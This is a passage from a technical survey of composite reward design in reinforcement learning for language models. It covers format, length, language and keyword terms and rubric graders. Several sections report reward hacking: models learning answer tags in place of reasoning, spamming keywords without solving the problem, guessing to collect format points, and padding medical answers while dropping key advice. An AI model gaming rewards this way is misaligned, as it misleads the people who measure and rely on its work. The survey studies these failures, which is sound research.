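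In another CorrGRPO run, Hu and colleagues rewarded programs only for running and passing, with equal weights. The share of programs that ran levelled off at 92–96% after about 100 steps, while the pass rate kept rising during this plateau, from about 36% to 54%. The easy term levelled off first, as theory predicts, but this did not keep the hard one from improving.

### Hard terms that ordinary GRPO learned

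Even with the usual normalization, the easy term does not always dominate training. Hu and colleagues also trained agents that read text containing hidden malicious instructions. The agents earned one point for completing the user's task and another for not carrying out the attacker's. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model already resisted 96% of attacks, though it often failed the user's task too. GRPO still raised task completion under attack from 14.6% to 66.9%, and CorrGRPO raised it to 84.4%. Task completion could improve because a starting rate near 15% produces mixed groups often enough to learn from, while attack resistance had little left to gain.

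The skill did not always transfer. On a separate benchmark without attacks, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 64.8% of tasks before training, 30.0% after GRPO and 59.8% after CorrGRPO.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the weights of the running example, 0.1 for format and 0.9 for correctness. Their models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After GRPO training on puzzles with three or four numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly all of the three-number puzzles and 94% of the four-number ones at least once in 32 attempts. It even solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers. A model can therefore still learn the hard term when the reward includes a small format bonus. However, these figures exclude unstable runs, which Park and colleagues discarded, removing one of the three seeds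 for both the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

### The disagreement over GDPO

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GDPO was usually a few points better than GRPO. Jiang and colleagues, who used GDPO as a baseline for their own method, DVAO, found that GDPO did worse than GRPO on mathematics. They gave equal weight to a reward for correct answers and a reward for responses of at most 4,000 tokens, and trained for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. The table gives averages over five test sets. "Plain decoupling" normalizes each term separately, as GDPO does, but omits GDPO's final division by the standard deviation of the batch.

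| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base: correct | Within limit | Qwen3-8B-Base: correct | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 39.9% | 77.8% | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| GRPO, both terms | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Plain decoupling | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

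GDPO roughly halved both models' accuracy while length compliance rose to nearly 100%. Meeting the length limit did not require this loss of accuracy, since responses averaged only about 800 tokens at the start and DVAO reached the same compliance with three times GDPO's accuracy.

One explanation is that the length term was close to saturated, so normalizing it separately magnified its few remaining failures. The effect is modest. At 90.4% compliance, the normalized gap for length is about 3.4, compared with 2.3 for correctness at 25.8%, so length counts about one and a half times as much as the equal weights imply. The tool-calling results offer some support for this explanation, since format compliance started between 0% and 6% there and GDPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO.

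The main evidence against this explanation is that plain decoupling magnifies the length term in the same way, yet scored within a point of GRPO. A nearly saturated length term also doesn't always reduce accuracy much. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which already kept 89% of its responses to the MATH test set within the limit, and its accuracy on that set fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%.

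The remaining step, division across the batch, multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same number, so it cannot favour length over correctness, but it can make individual updates very large. Suppose one group in ten contains a single overlong response and nothing varies in the other groups. GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87, and GDPO gives it about −12. Liu and colleagues replaced groups without variation in their mathematics runs, which limits this effect, and used 512 prompts per batch. Jiang and colleagues list no such filter and used 128 prompts. The optimizer would compensate for a lasting change in scale, but not for sudden jumps between batches.

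Unstable training fits the other results better than a bias towards length does. When Jiang and colleagues raised the weight of correctness from 0.1 to 0.9 on the smaller model, GDPO's scores moved erratically instead of improving. On tool calling with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 44.3% with plain decoupling, while GDPO reached 60.1%. Liu and colleagues had likewise found that GDPO sometimes failed to converge without the batch step. The batch step thus appears to prevent failures in some settings and to accompany them in others. Liu and colleagues also used models that already had instruction or reasoning training, while Jiang and colleagues started their mathematics runs from base models.

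Other groups have also tested the method, but each was promoting a method of its own. The scores below are average accuracies or pass rates, except the caption scores, which come from a benchmark of correctness and detail.

| Tested by | Task and model | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
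| Jiang and colleagues | Tool calls, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.8 | 58.4 | 60.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.8 | 39.0 | 13.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |
| Ye and colleagues | Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 38.0 | 52.0 |

On the three smaller code models, GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other. The strongest result in GDPO's favour comes from captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewarded captions for precision, coverage of a reference caption and good writing. The writing score counted only if the caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. With GRPO's normalization, captions shrank from 131 to 96 words and quality fell below that of the untrained model. A GDPO run without the length condition failed similarly, scoring 39.0 with 81-word captions. Short captions contain fewer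 mistakes, so a model can easily raise precision by leaving things out. Ye and colleagues interpret the result as GRPO losing the distinctions between terms, but the model may also have favoured precision because it was easy to raise.

DVAO's lead over GRPO is harder to explain. DVAO keeps GRPO's balance between the terms within each group and changes only the size of the updates, yet it beat GRPO by 3.2 points on the smaller mathematics model and 1.2 on the larger. Jiang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so part of this lead may be due to chance. The runs with correctness alone are more informative. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they finished at least five points above every method that added the length term.

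### A single reward, with and without the division

Experiments with a single reward show how the division affects training when there is no easy term to benefit from it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps, using four variants of the formula. Dr. GRPO, which also drops GRPO's adjustment for response length, scored 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, while standard GRPO scored 52.6% with one seed. The averages of the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Removing the division therefore made little difference, in line with the tool-calling accuracies of 30.2% and 29.3% above.

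Changing the prompt made a far larger difference than switching between any two of the formulas. With three worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved 18.3% of the problems. With the bare question it solved 0.23%, and training from there reached only 8.9% with one seed and 1.3% with the other. The gap of more than 40 points between the two prompts after training fits the theory's emphasis on starting pass rates.

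Hou also tested grader noise by reversing 10% of the grader's verdicts at random. In a group of eight wrong answers, this marks at least one as correct 57% of the time, and the normalization then gives that answer a large advantage. The two runs still achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement that exact grading produced, compared with 30% and 16% when only the format was rewarded. These results fit the earlier distinction between grader noise, which largely cancels out, and spread, whose effect accumulates.

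## Training reports: format rewards

Several groups have published curves from training runs that reward correctness and format together. The format score typically reaches its ceiling early, while accuracy keeps rising for much longer. The theory predicts this order, but another, simpler explanation is that many graders can find an answer only in the expected format, so learning the format also raises the correctness score.

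### The DeepSeek recipe

Much of this work copies the recipe that *DeepSeek-R1* introduced in January 2025, which weights rewards for accuracy and format equally. DeepSeek prompted its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The main training figure plots accuracy on AIME and response length over about 10,000 steps, but not the format score, so readers can't tell from it which term the model learned first.

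### Format first, accuracy later

In March 2025, *Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues) applied the recipe to models that answer questions about images. A response earned 1 point for the correct tags and up to 1 point for the answer. The paper uses the term "greedy reward stratification" for the model's tendency to pursue easier rewards, such as format, before harder ones, such as accuracy.

Tan and colleagues compare the curves for reasoning length, format score and accuracy. The reasoning first gets shorter, then grows and levels off. When it is near its shortest, the format score reaches its first peak and accuracy starts to climb rapidly. They infer that the model first simplifies its output to fit the format, then becomes more accurate once the format score can rise no further.

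The format also caused a sharp drop in accuracy on CLEVR-Math, a test of counting objects in pictures, but accuracy recovered within the first 100 steps. The model had been answering directly, and the new format required it to write out its reasoning, which it initially did badly. By the end of training, the 2-billion-parameter model had improved from 82.4% to 98.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 98.6% to 99.4%. Both also improved by more than 10 points on a related test outside the training data.

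Xie and colleagues found the same order in a May 2025 study of rewards for intermediate answers. The format score levelled off quickly while accuracy kept improving, whether the model gave one answer at the end or several along the way. Their main runs used PPO, so format can evidently come first without group normalization. The models could already follow the new format before training, though with some loss of accuracy. Xie and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was the quality of the reasoning rather than its layout.

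Accuracy does not always improve faster when the format score peaks. *Tina* (2025) trained small reasoning models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In most runs, the format score and response length had a clear turning point, but accuracy had no corresponding one. Models also do not always learn format first, since the model in the tool-calling run never learned it.

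These curves show the order in which the scores improved, but not that format took training signal away from accuracy, because two terms that never affect each other would also finish at different times. One term can hold back another in GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's total reward. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, four are well formatted, and one is both. With equal weights, the advantage gap between correct and incorrect rollouts with the same formatting is 1.51. If all eight were well formatted, it would be 2.31. Accuracy could therefore speed up when format saturates, as in *Reason-RFT*. But the learning curve for a single hard term also starts flat and then steepens.

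The early drop in length is also weak evidence. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained a mathematics model with three different rewards. Responses got shorter over the first 30 steps with all three, including the one that rewarded only correctness.

A second run without the format term would be a better test. *AdaMame* (2026), a paper on reasoning in several languages, made this comparison with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 67.9% with the correctness reward alone and 66.2% with the format reward added. If the format term weakened the correctness signal, the lasting loss of accuracy was small, and the 1.7-point gap could also come from chance differences between runs.

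### Answers the grader cannot read

If a grader reads only tagged or boxed answers, learning the format can raise measured accuracy even when the model solves no more problems than before.

Du, Tang and colleagues separated the two effects in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) by scoring mathematics answers in three ways. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer in the expected tag or box. Lenient accuracy also accepts a correct final number outside it. The tag rate is the share of responses that use the tag or box, whether or not the answer is right. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from two separate evaluations, so the untrained model appears twice.

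| Evaluation | Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Short run | Trained | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Extended run | Untrained | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Extended run | Trained for 2,000 more steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

In the short run, strict accuracy more than tripled, but lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Strict accuracy roughly equals lenient accuracy times the tag rate. That product rose from 2.5% to 16.4%. It would have reached 14.7% if only the tag rate had changed, so about 87% of the increase came from the higher tag rate.

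The pattern carried over to other problems. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points of strict accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test, but only 3 points of lenient accuracy.

The extended run also improved the model's reasoning. Lenient accuracy was 10.8 points higher than before training, and strict accuracy had caught up with it, so better formatting could add almost nothing more. Up to the earlier plateau, the model had mostly learned the format. Du and colleagues attribute that plateau to a learning rate that shrank over the run, rather than to a limit on what the model could learn.

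### What changed inside the model

Du and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks the activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature stands for from the text that activates it. The researchers trained one autoencoder on data from all stages of the run so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

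The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in the problems grew weaker. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps, and features related to reasoning changed later.

The shrinking learning rate exaggerates this contrast, because later steps changed the model less, but it cannot explain all of it. If the rate fell to zero along a cosine curve over the 600 steps, with no warm-up, the first 50 steps would account for about 17% of the learning rate summed over all steps. The researchers saved the model only every 50 steps, so the data cannot show the order of changes within the first 50.

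To test whether these features caused the gain, Du and colleagues strengthened them in the untrained model. The tag rate rose from 9.2% to 60.0% and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's results in the short run. Lenient accuracy rose by about 6 points, again within the margin of error. Strengthening random features did not have the same effect.

However, removing a set of features linked to arithmetic from a trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set linked to format changed it by less than one percentage point. The format features therefore made answers easier for the grader to find, but the model did not depend on them to calculate.

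The reward in this study had no separate format term. A response earned 1 if it was correct and in the right tag or box, and 0 otherwise. Format learning can therefore dominate the early part of a run even without a separate format reward.

The tag rate probably improved faster than lenient accuracy because learning to use the tag on one problem carries over to all the others, as with the 4,000-token limit in the NVIDIA experiments. Starting pass rates do not explain the result. In the simple model with a separate logit for each skill, the expected reward here is lenient accuracy times the tag rate. Under that model, lenient accuracy, which started at 27.5%, should initially improve almost twice as fast as the tag rate, which started at 9.2%.

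### Gains that depend on the answer extractor

The same confusion affects comparisons between finished models. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. The trained versions scored an average of 22.5 points higher when Lyu used scoring programs copied from public code, but only 4.0 points higher when Lyu scored the same responses with a single program that accepted any clearly stated answer, in a box or in the text.

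By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from format, or 77% when language models read the responses instead. Three of the four trained models came from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which rewarded only correctness, so these models also learned the format without a format term.

The inflation depends on how much of the format the model still has to learn. On free-form mathematics problems, both the base and trained models put at least 96% of their readable answers in a box, and the format gain was close to zero. Lyu also found almost no format gain in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe.

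Strict scoring can make one reward design look worse than another at teaching reasoning. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on a combination of three rewards scored 58.5% on GSM8K under strict scoring, while a model trained on one of the larger combinations scored 66.0%. With more flexible parsing, they scored 67.7% and 67.3%. The first model's answers were about as good, but it often put them in the wrong tag.

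### Training on format alone

If so much of the measured gain comes from format, a model should improve even when its reward ignores correctness. Xin and colleagues tested this by giving a reward of 1 to any response whose final answer was a valid mathematical expression, right or wrong. For about 15 steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way improved as quickly as one trained on correctness, and this early phase accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

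The results varied between models. These are average accuracies on three mathematics tests, and the last column gives the format-only gain as a share of the gain from rewarding correctness:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Format only | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math 1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 87% |
| Qwen-Math 7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 91% |
| Qwen-Math 72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 77% |
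| Llama 3.1 8B, further trained on mathematics | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 101% |
| Mathstral 7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 44% |

In a separate test on MATH-500, 87.3% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses had a valid format before training, and 61.7% were correct. Assuming badly formatted answers always count as wrong, about 71% of the well-formatted ones were correct. Format-only training raised this share to about 73%, and training on correctness raised it to 78%. Most of the format-only gain therefore came from more answers having a valid format, while the correctness reward also made well-formatted answers more likely to be correct.

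*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a similar result for a smaller Qwen mathematics model. A format-only reward improved the model's score on MATH-500 by about 29% and its average score by about 11%, but did not work as well as a reward for correct answers. Hou's format-only runs on GSM8K also scored far below runs with exact grading. Xin and colleagues expect format-only rewards to help little when a model lacks the underlying ability.

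Training only on format can also destroy a model's ability to solve problems. In a small experiment on GSM8K, a general-purpose Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 steps on each of three rewards. The accuracy figures are based on the last number in each response, so they do not depend on the tags.

| Reward | Format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
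| Format only | 43.8% → 100% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Correctness only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| 0.7 correctness + 0.3 format | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

With the format reward alone, accuracy had fallen to 6.0% by step 20, when format compliance was at 96.8%. That reward gives a guess in the right tag the same score as a careful solution. With the composite reward, accuracy dipped to 22.3% at step 20 and then recovered, ending within a percentage point of the run on correctness alone. The correctness term was apparently enough to prevent the collapse. Each reward had only one run and the test set was small, so that final difference means little, but the fall from 22.8% to 2.5% with format alone is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

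### When a format rule does harm

The composite reward in that experiment added a modest bonus for format and gave credit for correct answers outside the tags, which a stricter rule can penalize.

Zeng and colleagues compared their correctness-only reward with a version that gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as an answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B, which had trouble following the format, began to write much longer responses without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start but did worse later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. When trained without the penalty, the Llama model raised its average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 10.6% to 22.0%, and the Qwen model from 40.3% to 55.2%.

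The penalty can discourage good reasoning. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four give a wrong answer in a box, two give a correct answer without a box, and two give a wrong answer without one. The boxed answers score 0 and the others score −1, so the wrong boxed answers get an advantage of +1 and the correct unboxed ones get −1. If the reward instead gave one point for correctness and one for the box, and the grader could read unboxed answers, the correct unboxed answers would get an advantage of +0.58. The penalty harms weak models most because they produce many correct answers in the wrong format.

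*PrAg-PO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, likewise found that simple additive format rewards often worked best, while complicated rules could reduce accuracy. One rule, meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, allowed fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, but it could make training collapse early.

Even a simple format bonus can do harm when useful behaviour risks breaking the format. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to inspect. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to guess without inspecting any frames. A guess reliably earned the format points, but an attempt to inspect frames could contain a format error and earn nothing.

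Suppose that format and correctness are worth one point each and that a guess is right a quarter of the time. A guess then earns 1.25 points on average. If only half of the attempts to inspect frames are well formatted, inspecting earns at most 1 point on average, even if every well-formatted attempt is correct. Without the format reward, guessing earns 0.25 on average, and inspecting earns more if over half of the well-formatted attempts are correct.

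*FrameThinker* therefore dropped the format reward. An invalid action already ended the attempt and forfeited the accuracy reward, so training still encouraged the model to use the correct format.

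## Training reports: language-consistency, length and keyword rewards

Rewards for reasoning in one language, keeping answers short or including certain words also affect the content of a response, while a rule about tags or boxes mostly affects its layout. If accuracy falls after a designer adds one of these rewards, the model may have learned the easy term instead of the hard one, or the two terms may conflict so that the model cannot fully satisfy both.

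### Why reasoning models mix languages

A reward for the final answer leaves the model free to reason in any language. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correctness and format, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traces language mixing to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On Chinese versions of the MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was trained on written answers and human preferences, switched languages on 8.8% of problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model that had also gone through reinforcement learning with checkable answers, switched on 77.4%. QwQ almost never switched when prompted in English. In checkpoints from another training run, mixing increased over time, and mixed-language responses did better than single-language ones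 in the same group, so GRPO gave them higher advantages.

A model can switch languages almost completely during training. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a Ukrainian translation of GSM8K with a reward for correctness. The model's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words in its reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3%. A smaller Qwen model kept to Ukrainian on the same problems but gained only 5 points.

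Models shift further towards English on harder problems. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, 94% of the words in the Qwen model's reasoning on that test were Korean. When the training set also included harder problems, the share was 14.5%, and accuracy on a Korean version of MATH-500 was 46.7% instead of 27.1%. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found more mixing on harder tasks, although the final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

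No easy term is involved in this drift. English is simply the language in which these models most often find the right answer.

### Rewards for staying in one language

To keep R1's reasoning readable, DeepSeek added a language-consistency term:

consistency = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* describes adding this fraction directly to the rest of the reward. It also compares runs of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without the term. Consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the term and stayed stable with it. Adding the term left mathematics scores comparable but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted this small drop because people found the output easier to read.

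The French company Mistral used a smaller bonus in its first reasoning models, which *Magistral* (2025) describes. The reward is close to the running example of nine parts correctness and one part format:

| Term | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | Required tags, and a boxed answer or a code block |
| Correctness | 0.9 | The answer matches the reference, or the code passes all tests |
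| Language | 0.1 | Problem, reasoning and answer are in the same language |
| Length | 0 to −0.1 | The response comes close to the maximum length |

Mistral's grader gives zero to a response with the wrong format and does not check it further. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. The larger model, Magistral Medium, then reasoned in the language of the question with little mixing. It scored 73.6% on AIME 2024 in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in the other languages. The model had a roughly similar gap before this training, so the language-consistency reward may not have caused it.

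A bonus of 0.1 may have been enough because switching to English would have raised accuracy too little to outweigh it. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability q if it reasons in the language of the question, and with probability e if it switches to English. Leaving out the format points, it earns an average of 0.1 + 0.9q if it stays in the language and 0.9e if it switches. Staying therefore earns more as long as switching would raise accuracy by less than 11 points. The accuracy gaps between languages on AIME were 4.3 to 9.9 points. These gaps are only a rough guide, because they compare questions in different languages rather than different ways of reasoning about the same question. A weaker model with a larger gap between its languages would need a larger bonus.

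Mistral's normalization also preserved the nine-to-one ratio between the correctness and language rewards, because it used the standard deviation of a whole minibatch instead of each group's. Mistral chose this method after finding that test scores did not differ significantly whether it normalized by group, by minibatch or not at all.

The trade-off is clearer in the Llama model from the Ukrainian experiment. With a consistency reward, it kept almost entirely to Ukrainian, but its accuracy improved less than it did without the reward. The effect on accuracy was smaller for the Qwen model trained on Korean GSM8K. On a Korean test of general knowledge, the consistency reward raised the share of Korean words from 71.6% to 75.2% and lowered accuracy from 31.5% to 31.0%.

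### Displacement or conflict

If the language term only displaces the correctness term, the model could reason just as well in the required language but gets too little training signal about its answers. More training, or a gate on the language term, should then close the accuracy gap. If the two goals conflict, the model reasons less well in the required language, and some of the gap should remain under any reward.

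Forcing a finished model to use one language helps separate these explanations, because no further training takes place. Li, Xin and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered Chinese questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points, which displacement cannot explain. But the same restriction raised accuracy on problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers suggest that the model's training data contained such problems mostly in Chinese, and that switching to English made its answers to them less accurate.

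*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) also found that enforcing a single language significantly reduced performance. Models trained on Chinese or German problems without a language constraint ended up with 0% consistency in those languages.

Another way to separate the explanations is to train two models with the same terms and weights but reward a different language in each. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues did this with nine models and 11 languages in *GRPO Beyond English* (2026). A correct answer earned one point. Only correct answers could earn an extra half point for format and another for reasoning in the chosen language (either English or the language of the prompt).

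With either reward, over 90% of responses used the rewarded language on languages from the training set. Rewarding English gave higher accuracy, by 1.3 to 4.1 points on average depending on the model. The accuracy gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese and Japanese.

Displacement is unlikely to explain this gap. Both versions had a language term of the same size, and the gate denied wrong answers any language reward. The variation between languages also fits a conflict between language and accuracy, since models usually reason less well in languages that are rare in their training data. Starting pass rates may still contribute, because some models seldom reasoned in the prompt's language before training. Dobler and colleagues rewarded that language only if at least 2.5% of a model's initial responses used it.

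Displacement also occurred in preliminary experiments, where models sometimes overfitted to the format reward or collapsed in languages with little training data. In theory, displacement should be worst in these languages because correct answers are rare. The final design, which gated the bonuses, avoided both problems.

The conflict itself may shrink with practice. Dobler and colleagues note that earlier work, with little or no training in the required language, found accuracy losses of 10 points or more. Several other projects try to reduce the conflict as well:

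- *Think Natively* (2025) adds a term for how closely the reasoning matches the reasoning in English.
- *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) does most of the reasoning in English but keeps key Korean terms. Training examples in this style usually gave better results than examples in one language.
- *LANG* (2026) pays one point only if the language, format and answer are all right, and combines this reward with hints.

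An all-or-nothing reward like *LANG*'s has no weights to balance, but it makes success rarer. If a model uses the right language in 20% of its rollouts and solves 10% of the problems, and the two are independent, only 2% of rollouts receive any reward. About 15% of groups of eight rollouts then contain a success, which explains the need for hints.

A more direct test would compare an additive language term with a gated one at the same final language consistency. If the gated run were more accurate, displacement would explain the difference. Any remaining accuracy gap between the gated run and a model free to reason in English would measure the conflict.

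### Length

In earlier training on human preferences, answers grew too long. The reward came from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that much of the gain in reward during such training came from longer answers. The designers had not written a length term, but the reward model tended to score long answers highly, and it was easier for the model being trained to lengthen its answers than to improve them.

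Developers responded by controlling for length. For R1's helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek built 66,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths overall. Optimizing this reward for long was still unsafe. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

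Later work suggests that extra length is sometimes a symptom of a poor reward rather than the cause of worse answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used checklists to train a model to answer medical questions. Its answers became about four times as long and did much worse on criteria written by physicians. Halving the length limit during training made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their score on those criteria.

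Reasoning models have the opposite problem when the reward favours short responses. In the clearest case, NVIDIA's accuracy-plus-length experiment, models learned brevity first and correctness dropped. Magistral's penalty did not have this effect because it stayed at zero until a response came near the maximum length, so shortening most responses did not increase their reward. Mistral also raised that threshold from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens so that responses could keep growing. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6% over the whole run.

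### Keywords and other checkable instructions

Users often attach conditions to a request, such as a minimum length or a list of words to include. A short program can check many of these conditions, which makes them convenient rewards. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO and a reward that added up the conditions each response met.

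In the table, IFEval tests 25 types of condition that were also in the training data, IFBench tests 58 new types, and AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of answers.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Conditions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Conditions and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on conditions alone greatly improved compliance, even with unfamiliar conditions, but general quality fell by about a third. A language model judge also preferred the original model's answers when given the requests without the conditions. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by only one or two points.

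In one extreme example, the model had to work out what price would maximize a flower shop's profit. Its answer also had to use the word "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, run to at least 972 words and contain six highlighted passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, without working on the problem.

Unlike the composite rewards discussed so far, this one had no term for solving the problem. That is why the model neglected the task, and why adjusting the existing weights could not have helped.

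Pyatkin and colleagues therefore added a score S from a general reward model. If V is the reward for meeting the conditions, the new reward is

- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above a threshold
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is at or below the threshold
- V if V is zero or less

The threshold was close to the reward model's average score. With one condition worth one point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and an answer that misses it earns nothing. Quality now affects the reward, but only if the answer meets at least one condition. With several conditions, keyword spam can still earn more than a good answer. A poor answer that meets five earns 4.5, while a good answer that meets three earns 4.

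This change restored most of the lost quality but erased about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. The quality term may not have caused all of that reduction, because the new run also used 8 rollouts per prompt instead of 16.

### Checklists graded by a language model

No program can check the whole of an answer that gives medical advice or a scientific explanation, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge each criterion. The reward is usually a weighted sum of these judgments, which makes a rubric a composite reward with many terms, some much easier to satisfy than others.

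Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rubric of weighted criteria as the reward. Most criteria required something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. These carried 90.2% of the weight, and the model's pass rate on them rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Criteria that required the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6% of the weight, and the pass rate on them fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

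The nominal weights are consistent with this pattern here, but starting pass rates do not explain it, because the model initially satisfied the absence criteria more often. Presence criteria may also be easier to improve on, because mentioning more topics, like following a format rule, is a habit that works on almost any prompt.

Three strong language models then compared medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

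These results come from a run with a fairly accurate training judge. With a weaker judge, overall quality fell about twice as much. In the weaker judge's medical run, the three strong models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria the judge newly accepted at the start of training, and 65% by the end. These errors consistently favoured certain kinds of answer, unlike random grader noise, and the model learned to give those kinds of answer.

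### Why easy criteria can outweigh the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the incentive by editing 300 medical answers from an untrained model and recording how the rubric score changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced. An answer could therefore lose its key advice and recover the points by naming one more relevant item.

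The table shows the predictable effect of training a 4-billion-parameter model on this reward. Coverage is the score on each prompt's detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
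| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell by about 20 points within the first 50 steps. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

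Grouping the criteria helped, but changing the weights did not. Each group covers one stage of a medical consultation and earns points only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

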